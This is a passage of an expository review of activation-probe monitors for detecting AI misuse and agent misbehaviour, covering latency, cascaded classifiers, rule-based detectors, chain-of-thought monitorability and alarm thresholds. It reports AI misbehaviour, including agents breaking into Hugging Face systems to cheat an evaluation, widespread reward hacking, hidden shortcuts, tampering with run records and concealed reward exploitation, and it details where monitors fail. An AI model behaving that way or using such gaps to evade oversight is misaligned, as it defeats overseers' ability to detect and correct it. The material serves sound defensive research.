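| Probe shares one of the four GPUs | 4.8% | 3.72 seconds |
| Probe has a fifth GPU to itself | 0.6% | 3.50 seconds |

The 0.6% figure leaves out the cost of the fifth GPU. Output per GPU falls by about 20%, so the shared arrangement is cheaper for a company that can accept slightly slower replies.

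In these measurements, the program that received Beam's output passed on each token only after that token's score had arrived. An agent's tool calls need the same precaution. The model computes a token's activation when it takes that token as input, one forward pass after writing it. If the surrounding software runs a command as soon as it is complete, the last scores come too late. A gate can avoid this by holding the call until every token in it has a score.

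Even a probe that scores every token may raise its alarm late. Of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, Iris gave its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 10%, during it in 56%, and after it in 28%. It gave no alarm in the other 6%. A late alarm may still be early enough to stop the action if the first harmful chunk was only a request, but not if the agent had already run the command.

The timing was better in a replay of the 1,282 attacks that had succeeded against Beam, out of 15,507 attempts by an automated attacker. Iris flagged 1,171 of them before the model began its answer and another 24 while it was answering. Blocking those attacks would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

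### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger check

A probe uses so little computation that a company can run it on everything, set its threshold low, and check whatever it flags more closely. A false alarm at this first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's system this way. It targets misuse, specifically attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange, and those above its threshold go to a classifier trained from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which examines the user's prompt and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

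final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the exchange would go ahead. The probe's score can therefore still affect the outcome after the stronger check. On recorded attacks, the combination did better than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

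For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation and compares its refusal rate with 0.38% for the company's first system. The probe mainly saved computation, since a two-stage system without it needed about eight times as much. It doesn't explain the drop in refusals, because in the researchers' own comparison the system without a probe had a refusal rate of just 0.036%, and an older design had 0.073%.

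People hired to attack the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, but no method worked on all eight.

Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to the probe's score. Their system lets a prompt through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompts in between. This combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. On its own, the probe missed 42% of prompts in which another model had disguised a harmful request by working it into a story.

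Google has since added probes that detect cyber misuse to public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed this deployment, but the deployed probes may not include the exact one they selected.

### Combining small detectors with rules

The monitors above each have one probe for a broad kind of harm. If the company changes its policy, it has to label new data and train again, and the score doesn't explain what triggered the alarm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead train detectors for 23 narrow elements, such as making a threat, building trust, asking someone to click on something, or discussing tax. An operator then combines these in written rules. The rule for phishing, in which a message tricks people into giving away information, is:

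create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

The system can monitor for misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model, because a rule fires on what the model is doing whether or not a user asked for it. The test cases include users seeking help with scams and conversations in which the model reinforces someone's delusions. In another test, the model slipped self-promotion into medical advice, and a rule that combined "building trust" with "healthcare" caught 73% of the cases.

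To train a detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts expressing each element. They then told the monitored model to think about that element while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They used the output of the attention step in a range of layers, before the model adds it to the residual stream. Using these activations gave an average detection rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for the output of the feed-forward step. The detector is a small recurrent network that processes the activations in segments of five tokens. It gives each element its own probability, so it can detect several at once.

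On the open model Mistral-7B, the rules reached an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of harm, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about the same subjects. A classifier trained directly on these harms reached 0.97 but flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. The detectors added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token.

These results may overstate how well the system works, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. The rules flagged 0.8% of everyday conversations in one public collection and 8.8% in another. The rules can also be too broad. In most of the experiments, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, so two unrelated remarks far apart can together satisfy a rule. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model create content and that the topic be electoral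 politics, so a neutral voter guide would also satisfy it.

An operator could in principle write a rule for irreversible actions, such as one that applies when the model is both deleting data and concealing something from the user. That would need new detectors and new tests, since Rozenfeld and colleagues tested conversations and not tool calls.

### Monitoring the model's own misbehaviour

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. No user had asked them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it then introduced for training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. Classifiers that read the model's activations score every token it writes and pass suspicious cases to language models,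 which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these classifiers as the lowest layer of the system, below a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

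OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covered. The later stages presumably account for most of that, because probes have cost little to run elsewhere. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion, but not a deletion that takes effect immediately. Software would have to hold such a deletion automatically, based on the probe's score.

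The cheating that led to the break-in is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test or grader without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, presents monitors built to detect it. Goodfire examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test. The behaviour ranged from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a remembered solution word for word against instructions, so many of these runs were far less serious than a break-in.

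Goodfire's researchers used simple invented programming examples to find a direction for reward hacking, subtracting averages as Bajwa and Poesio did for deception. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding in the image the information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the programming examples, which suggests that the direction tracks gaming a measure in general, not just suspicious code.

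Reward hacking is so common here that stopping every flagged run would halt most of the work. Goodfire proposes pausing runs while a hack is in progress, and using the alarms to find tests that are broken or impossible to pass honestly, so developers can fix them before training continues. It reports that the probes work well on kinds of data they weren't trained on, and that they catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought.

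## What do activations reveal that the model's text does not?

Goodfire's probes caught cheating that language models reading the chain of thought missed, which suggests that activations contain information the text lacks. Researchers disagree about how much. Some point to models that act on considerations that never appear in their text. Others have found that a text-only classifier often does as well as a probe if both are trained on the same examples.

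### What models leave out of their reasoning

Written reasoning is still useful to a monitor, though it is unclear whether this will last. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors do better when they read the chain of thought than when they see only the model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without a matching improvement in behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, so counting only the admitted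 shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Models may also need to write less as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their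 reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes monitoring activations.

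Most of these tests measure what a model can do without writing, or what it can omit when told to, not how often models conceal anything in ordinary use. AISI gave no figure for that. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but their reasoning stayed transparent when they did. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity on the forum LessWrong, judged that people can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave, for example by reading the chain of thought.

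### Turning activations into sentences

A monitor may be able to read things from a model's activations that the model does not write down. A probe can only look for a concept that somebody has chosen in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built at Anthropic, that describes an activation in ordinary sentences without being given a concept to look for.

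The tool consists of two modified copies of the monitored model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two. A description that leaves out much of what the activation represents gives the reconstructor little to work with. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds each activation exactly. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

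The formula doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

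Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look in Claude Opus 4.6 for unspoken suspicion of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description at each one, and had another model check whether any description treated the situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses had such a description. On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, they ran the same check on 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. It flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

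Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of suspicion changed as expected. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be chance. The measure can also miss obvious suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less than the model's own writing showed, because it covered only 50 of several thousand tokens and often missed the relevant passage.

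One experiment also tested whether the described content affected the model's behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations at the end of that line referred to even numbers being rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. The unmentioned reward was therefore linked to the model's answer.

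The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These errors are less of a problem for an investigator who can check each lead than for a gate that has to decide within seconds.

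Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests of how informative the descriptions are. That line of code was in the prompt, so a careful reader could have guessed that it would influence the answer.

### Why an ideal reader would not need activations

This concession reflects a general argument about information. Let x be the complete sequence of tokens, including the system prompt, tool results and reasoning, and let θ be the model's weights, the parameters that training has set. Running the model calculates the activations h from these two alone:

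h = f(x; θ)

Once x and θ are fixed, h has only one possible value, apart from rounding differences between computers. Now let Y be whatever the monitor is trying to find out, such as whether the agent is about to delete data without permission. Anyone who already has x and θ could work out h, so being told h does not change the probability:

P(Y | x, θ, h) = P(Y | x, θ)

An ideal reader of the full text and the weights therefore learns nothing more from the activations, even about concepts the model never writes down. In the earlier question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the activation that represents it can be computed from the question and the weights. The reader doesn't know the random draws that will choose the next tokens, but the current activations don't contain those draws either.

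Real monitors are far from this ideal. Many receive only part of x, such as the tool calls without the reasoning. A text monitor normally has no access to θ, so it cannot be used to determine exactly how the model responds to a given text. It also has limited computing power, and that limit alone can make activations useful.

Suppose an agent reads a list of 20 invoice amounts and deletes the records only if the total is even. The text determines what the agent will do, and a reader who adds up the amounts can predict the action perfectly, but a classifier that looks only at which words occur gets almost no useful information from it. If the model has already added up the amounts and represents "even" along some direction in its activations, a probe can predict the action just as well as the reader with one weighted sum.

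Activations can also reveal less than the text. A probe that reads one layer at one token may miss a fact that the model represents elsewhere, or a fact that the model ignored but a text monitor would notice.

The equation no longer holds if someone changes the activations directly. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added a random direction, with either a positive or a negative sign, to the activations of Qwen3-14B. Monitors with access to the activations learned to identify the sign, even though the text contained no clue to it. Without such tampering, activations can only reduce the work a monitor has to do, and it takes experiments to measure by how much.

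### Original activations and altered copies

In their main experiments, Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the behaviour. They gave models anecdotes from an online forum, asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, and included a hint about the answer the user wanted. The models answered in one token, with no written reasoning. When a model followed the hint, the monitor had to decide whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers knew the correct label because they had also run the prompt without the hint.

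Each monitor was a set of small adjustments to the model's own weights, switched on only after the conversation had ended. It could use activations from every layer and token of the conversation, which avoided the risk of choosing the wrong layer. The researchers trained one monitor on the original conversations and three others on altered copies. The first altered copy paraphrased the prompt, the second kept the exact words but put the whole exchange in a single user message, and the third kept both words and format but added a system prompt stating that the conversation was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

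The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs. Its first two rows are simpler baselines.

| What the prediction uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own opinion, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| How strongly the model preferred its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased copy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
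| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation, added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best result for every model, but they beat the best copy by at most 0.014. The same ordering held in a second task, where an agent decided whether to accept a proposed code change and the contributor's notes contained a planted instruction to accept it. Much of the signal was also available from a single number in the original run, which was how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer. If the preference was slight, the hint had probably changed the model's answer.

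The advantage was often larger for decisions that were sensitive to wording. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed the answer the model gave without the hint. Every method did worse on these cases than on the rest, and the AUROC of the single-number baseline was up to 0.275 lower. The monitors trained on original activations had the highest average for all four models.

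All the trained monitors in this experiment, including those trained on altered copies, read activations of the same model. The small differences between them therefore show that rerunning the model on nearly the same text recovers most of what the original activations offered, not that an outside text monitor would do equally well. Replaying exactly the same tokens gave results almost identical to those from the stored originals, as the equation predicts. An investigator with the weights and a complete transcript can therefore recalculate the activations after an incident, but this doesn't help a gate that has to stop a tool call while it is still pending.

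### Monitors that repeat the model's own decision

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compare activations with text more directly in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They built 38 monitors that read activations to decide whether a user's request is harmful, and applied them to 15 open models. The monitors differed in method, training data and the token they read. Such a monitor is most useful when it recognises a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

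Every kind of monitor was close to perfect on requests similar to the training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The main test therefore used 2,248 requests reworded to look misleading. Of these, 1,712 were harmful, many presented with a persuasive excuse. The other 536 were harmless but sounded alarming or resembled a jailbreak.

The researchers used the model's refusals as a baseline. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32.1% of the harmful ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. Latent Guard, the published method in the table, compares an activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

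| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Activations at the end of the request | 36.0% |
| Word-based classifier | Text | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 32.7% |
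| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | Text | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 43.9% |

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate small model computes to summarise a text. The linear probe on activations and the linear classifier on embeddings performed about equally well after training on the same 4,000 examples. So did the two neural networks, one using activations and the other embeddings, after training on those examples. Latent Guard used 200 examples, and increasing that to 4,000 barely improved its performance at the end of the request.

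Latent Guard caught the most when it read the last activation before the reply, but the model also uses that activation to choose the first word of the reply. The monitor might therefore be detecting the model's decision to refuse instead of judging the request. Mishra and colleagues tested this on requests that one model refused and another answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which model A's score predicts A's own refusals on the requests where A and B disagree. Then

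Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is 0 if both scores depend only on the request, because they then cannot match two opposite sets of decisions, and it is positive if each score follows its own model's decisions. On the reworded requests, a model's own probability of opening with a refusal had a Π of 0.49, and Latent Guard, applied just before the reply, had a Π of 0.42. Every reader with a Π of at least 0.25 caught more than the model's refusals did, typically by 4 to 10 percentage points. The other readers all had a Π of 0.18 or below, and none had a typical gain of more than 3 points.

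The monitors that beat the model's refusals were therefore largely detecting the model's own tendency to refuse. Part of their gain may also come from the researchers counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 harmful requests that this method had counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others gave a partial or sanitised answer or refused in different words.

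A monitor that follows the model's decision tends to fail when the model does. In one test, a user asked how people create fraudulent documents and presented the question as fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B explained how to fabricate invoices, and none of the three monitors (Latent Guard, the linear probe and Llama Guard 3) flagged the request.

Activations did have some advantages over text. On harmful requests with a persuasive excuse, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and it was higher in all 15 models. Probes trained on enough examples were also much better at ignoring alarming words in harmless requests, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". When the researchers set the threshold using only such harmless requests, the probes caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than the model refused,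 while the neural network on sentence embeddings caught 3 points more. But at that threshold the linear probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests that resembled a jailbreak, while the model refused 4% of them.

### When each result holds

Whether a request is harmful depends mainly on the request, so its text gives a classifier with good training data most of the information required. Mishra and colleagues' results apply to that task and to methods that read activations at a single token. Their study did not test probes that combine evidence from many tokens. The Iris probe does this, but its lead over text monitors may come from its training examples rather than from information missing from the text.

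Whether an agent is about to misbehave depends on the model as well as the request. Oldfield and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, with two possible answers and no long sequence of actions. They warn that the single-number baseline may fail on behaviour that emerges only over a long task. The size of the original activations' small benefit might also differ on such tasks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the activations with what Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions, but not with what a capable reader could have inferred from the whole prompt. Many test scenarios look artificial, so a text monitor might have guessed that the model would notice. Their results are good evidence that a model's written account can be incomplete, but weaker evidence that only the activations could have revealed the suspicion.

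Activations have a stronger advantage over text when the cause of an action lies in the model's weights and not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to hide that it was doing so. Investigating agents that could talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations worked out this motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The verbalizer that wrote these descriptions started as a copy of the same model, so it may have drawn some of its answers from its own weights instead of from the activation. Both sources contain information that is not available to someone who reads only the conversation.

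An operator can test whether activations help in a particular deployment by training a text classifier on the same labelled examples as the probe and comparing how many cases each catches at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch equally many, the probe may still be worth running because it takes less compute and can produce a score before a tool call runs.

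## How reliable is an alarm based on activations?

To compare a probe with a text classifier at the same false-alarm rate, an operator needs a threshold for each. Many studies of probes report mainly AUROC, which doesn't involve a threshold. AUROC measures how often a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one across all such pairs, but the share of harmful cases an alarm catches at a low false-alarm rate depends on how they compare with the few harmless cases that score highest.

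A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every harmful case if few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmless cases and some harmful ones. Eight harmless cases score above all the harmful ones, and the other 92 score below them all. A random harmful case then outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most five harmless cases has to be above every harmful case's score, so the monitor catches none of the harmful cases. If the operator could accept 8% false alarms, the same monitor would catch all of them.

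### A high AUROC with no detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar failure in an agent running the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. After the agent had read a tool result containing a planted instruction, a monitor used the model's activations to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out. Gao ran each case ten times. In 38 of the test cases, the agent carried out the instruction at least once.

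Gao set the thresholds beforehand on separate cases, with a 5% limit on false alarms. Results were counted by case, so one alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the model's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts but caught none of the 38 cases at its 5% threshold.

Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. The test had only 38, so Gao labels its support insufficient. The shortfall hardly changes the result for this monitor. If the cases are independent, a monitor that catches 8% of such cases would miss all 38 only about 4% of the time.

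The thresholds meant for 10% had a different problem: they produced more false alarms than intended. Of the 75 cases with at least one harmless attempt, the monitor that read only the last token raised a false alarm in 14 (18.7%), and the monitor that combined activations with text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had been of the same kind as those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of tasks therefore probably differed in some way that affected the scores.

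The table compares these results with those from two other settings, in which the monitor had to recognise high-stakes messages or predict whether a model would refuse a request.

| Setting | What the monitor reads | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
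| | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| | Text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| | Text and activations | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

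Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and by 11 points for refusals. The text monitor for high-stakes messages was only a word-based classifier, so activations might have added less to a better one. The smaller gain for refusals is more convincing because that text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Some of the refusal test requests had appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that had not. But no monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao had required at both limits.

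An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of task. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can lead to a worse alarm. Gao retrained the refusal probe to rank cases well only in the range where it flags at most 10% of harmless requests. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This isn't a reliable method, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original.

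### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task, and a monitor that checks each call has many chances to raise a false alarm. If p is the false-alarm rate of a single check, a harmless task gets through n independent checks without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate for the task is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors on separate calls are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls will wrongly flag 40% of harmless ten-call tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40) and 64% of those with twenty calls. Keeping the false-alarm rate for ten-call tasks at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per call.

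Real checks are rarely independent, because whatever makes one call look suspicious is often still there at the next. With n checks per task and an alarm rate of p per check, the rate per task can be as low as p if the same few tasks set off all the alarms, or as high as n · p (capped at 1) if no two alarms fall in the same task. An operator therefore has to measure the rate on whole tasks.

Raghav (2026) tested such an alarm in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One agent pressed a second agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. Before each of the second agent's calls to its model, Qwen3-32B, a probe read the activations and predicted whether that call would leak the secret. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control runs where nobody asked for the secret.

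The probe flagged 31 of 38 leaking calls. The runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. At that length, the formula predicts at least one alarm in 69% of runs. The measured figure was 59%, because the alarms tended to cluster. If each alarm halted the agent, most of these harmless runs would stop early. Sending each flagged call to a reviewer instead would be less disruptive, though only 24% of them were leaks.

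With its threshold set to flag about one harmless run in twenty, the alarm caught only 10 of the 38 leaking runs. Adding a second detector that read the same input as text did not help, although two-stage designs can cut false alarms. When Raghav required both detectors to agree, with the same limit on false alarms, the best pair caught 9 of the 38.

Some of the false alarms may occur because the probe seems to be much more sensitive to whether the agent is about to disclose something than to whether the disclosure is allowed. In additional runs, at least 97% of disclosures made just after the agent had read the secret crossed the threshold, whether or not the operator's rule allowed them.

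The probe was also reliable only at the last moment. In scenarios that Raghav had left out of its training, its AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for whether the run would ever leak. An alarm this late can still stop the leak if a gate holds the call, because the probe produces its score before the model writes anything.

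### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator sets a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless cases, and a small sample can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. The most cautious choice that still allows alarms is to put the threshold at the highest score in the sample. Consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every case in the sample happens to fall below that score. For m independent cases the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, and for 95% confidence it must be at most 0.05:

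0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. Stricter limits need many more:

| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With a larger sample of harmless scores, the operator can use a lower threshold and catch more harm. For the 5% limit, Gao set the threshold at the second-highest of 100 harmless scores on AgentDojo and the twelfth-highest of 372 in the refusal setting.

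The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case if the limit applies to tasks. They must also come from the kind of work the agent will do in use. The calculation covers only false alarms, so a threshold that meets the limit may still miss nearly every harmful case, as happened on AgentDojo.

In Gao's fourth setting, an agent used a web browser to work in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. A probe predicted whether the agent's task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.874. But Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates for setting the threshold, too few even for the 10% limit. Under the rule fixed in advance, the monitor had to abstain, so it raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have made an inactive monitor look perfect.

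### When harm is rare

Even a monitor that meets its limit can produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor detects 93% of harmful tasks and flags 5% of harmless ones, rates close to those the Iris probe achieved on whole conversations.

true alarms = 0.93 × 10 = 9.3

false alarms = 0.05 × 999,990 ≈ 50,000

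The company gets about nine true alarms and 50,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 5,400 is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless task in 107,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is that low would take over 320,000 independent harmless cases.

When harm is common, a much larger share of the same kind of monitor's alarms are real. *StepShield* (2026) reports a text monitor that detected 95.4% of rogue agent runs and flagged 5.6% of the others, rates very close to those in the example. Because 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were real. Researchers put many harmful cases into a test set to measure detection, so the share of real alarms in a test is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

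Figures from OpenAI suggest that people can follow up a monitor's alarms only if they are very rare. AINews reports that the company's text monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity and went to human reviewers, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity. A monitor that flagged 5% of the same runs would have sent reviewers at least half a million. We can't tell from the low number of alerts how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

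### New tasks and new users

An alarm's threshold is reliable only to the extent that the cases used to set it resemble the cases that arrive later. A probe that relies on a correlated feature, such as a full disk, may fail in new circumstances. Even a probe that still ranks new cases well may need a different threshold for them.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with jailbreak detectors. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. Across four open models, a linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of the real prompts. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with stored harmful and harmless examples, flagged 11.6% to 27.2%. They calculated that setting thresholds on only 200 prompts could, by chance, raise the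 false alarm rate to about 9% at most.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rates back to roughly 5% but lowered detection rates. The linear probe's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the detectors that use the model's internal signals had an average detection rate above 42% on any of the four models.

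These averages hide some families that the detectors missed almost entirely. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but caught only 0.2% of its prompts. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of the family when it flagged 7.6%. Much as in the invented example with 100 harmless cases, the harmful prompts have nearly identical scores just below the threshold, so a tiny change in the threshold takes the monitor from catching almost none of them to catching all of them.

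Adding examples of a missed family doesn't always solve the problem. When Tehabsim and colleagues added such examples to MTK's stored ones, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On a third model, Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the added family and cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10%.

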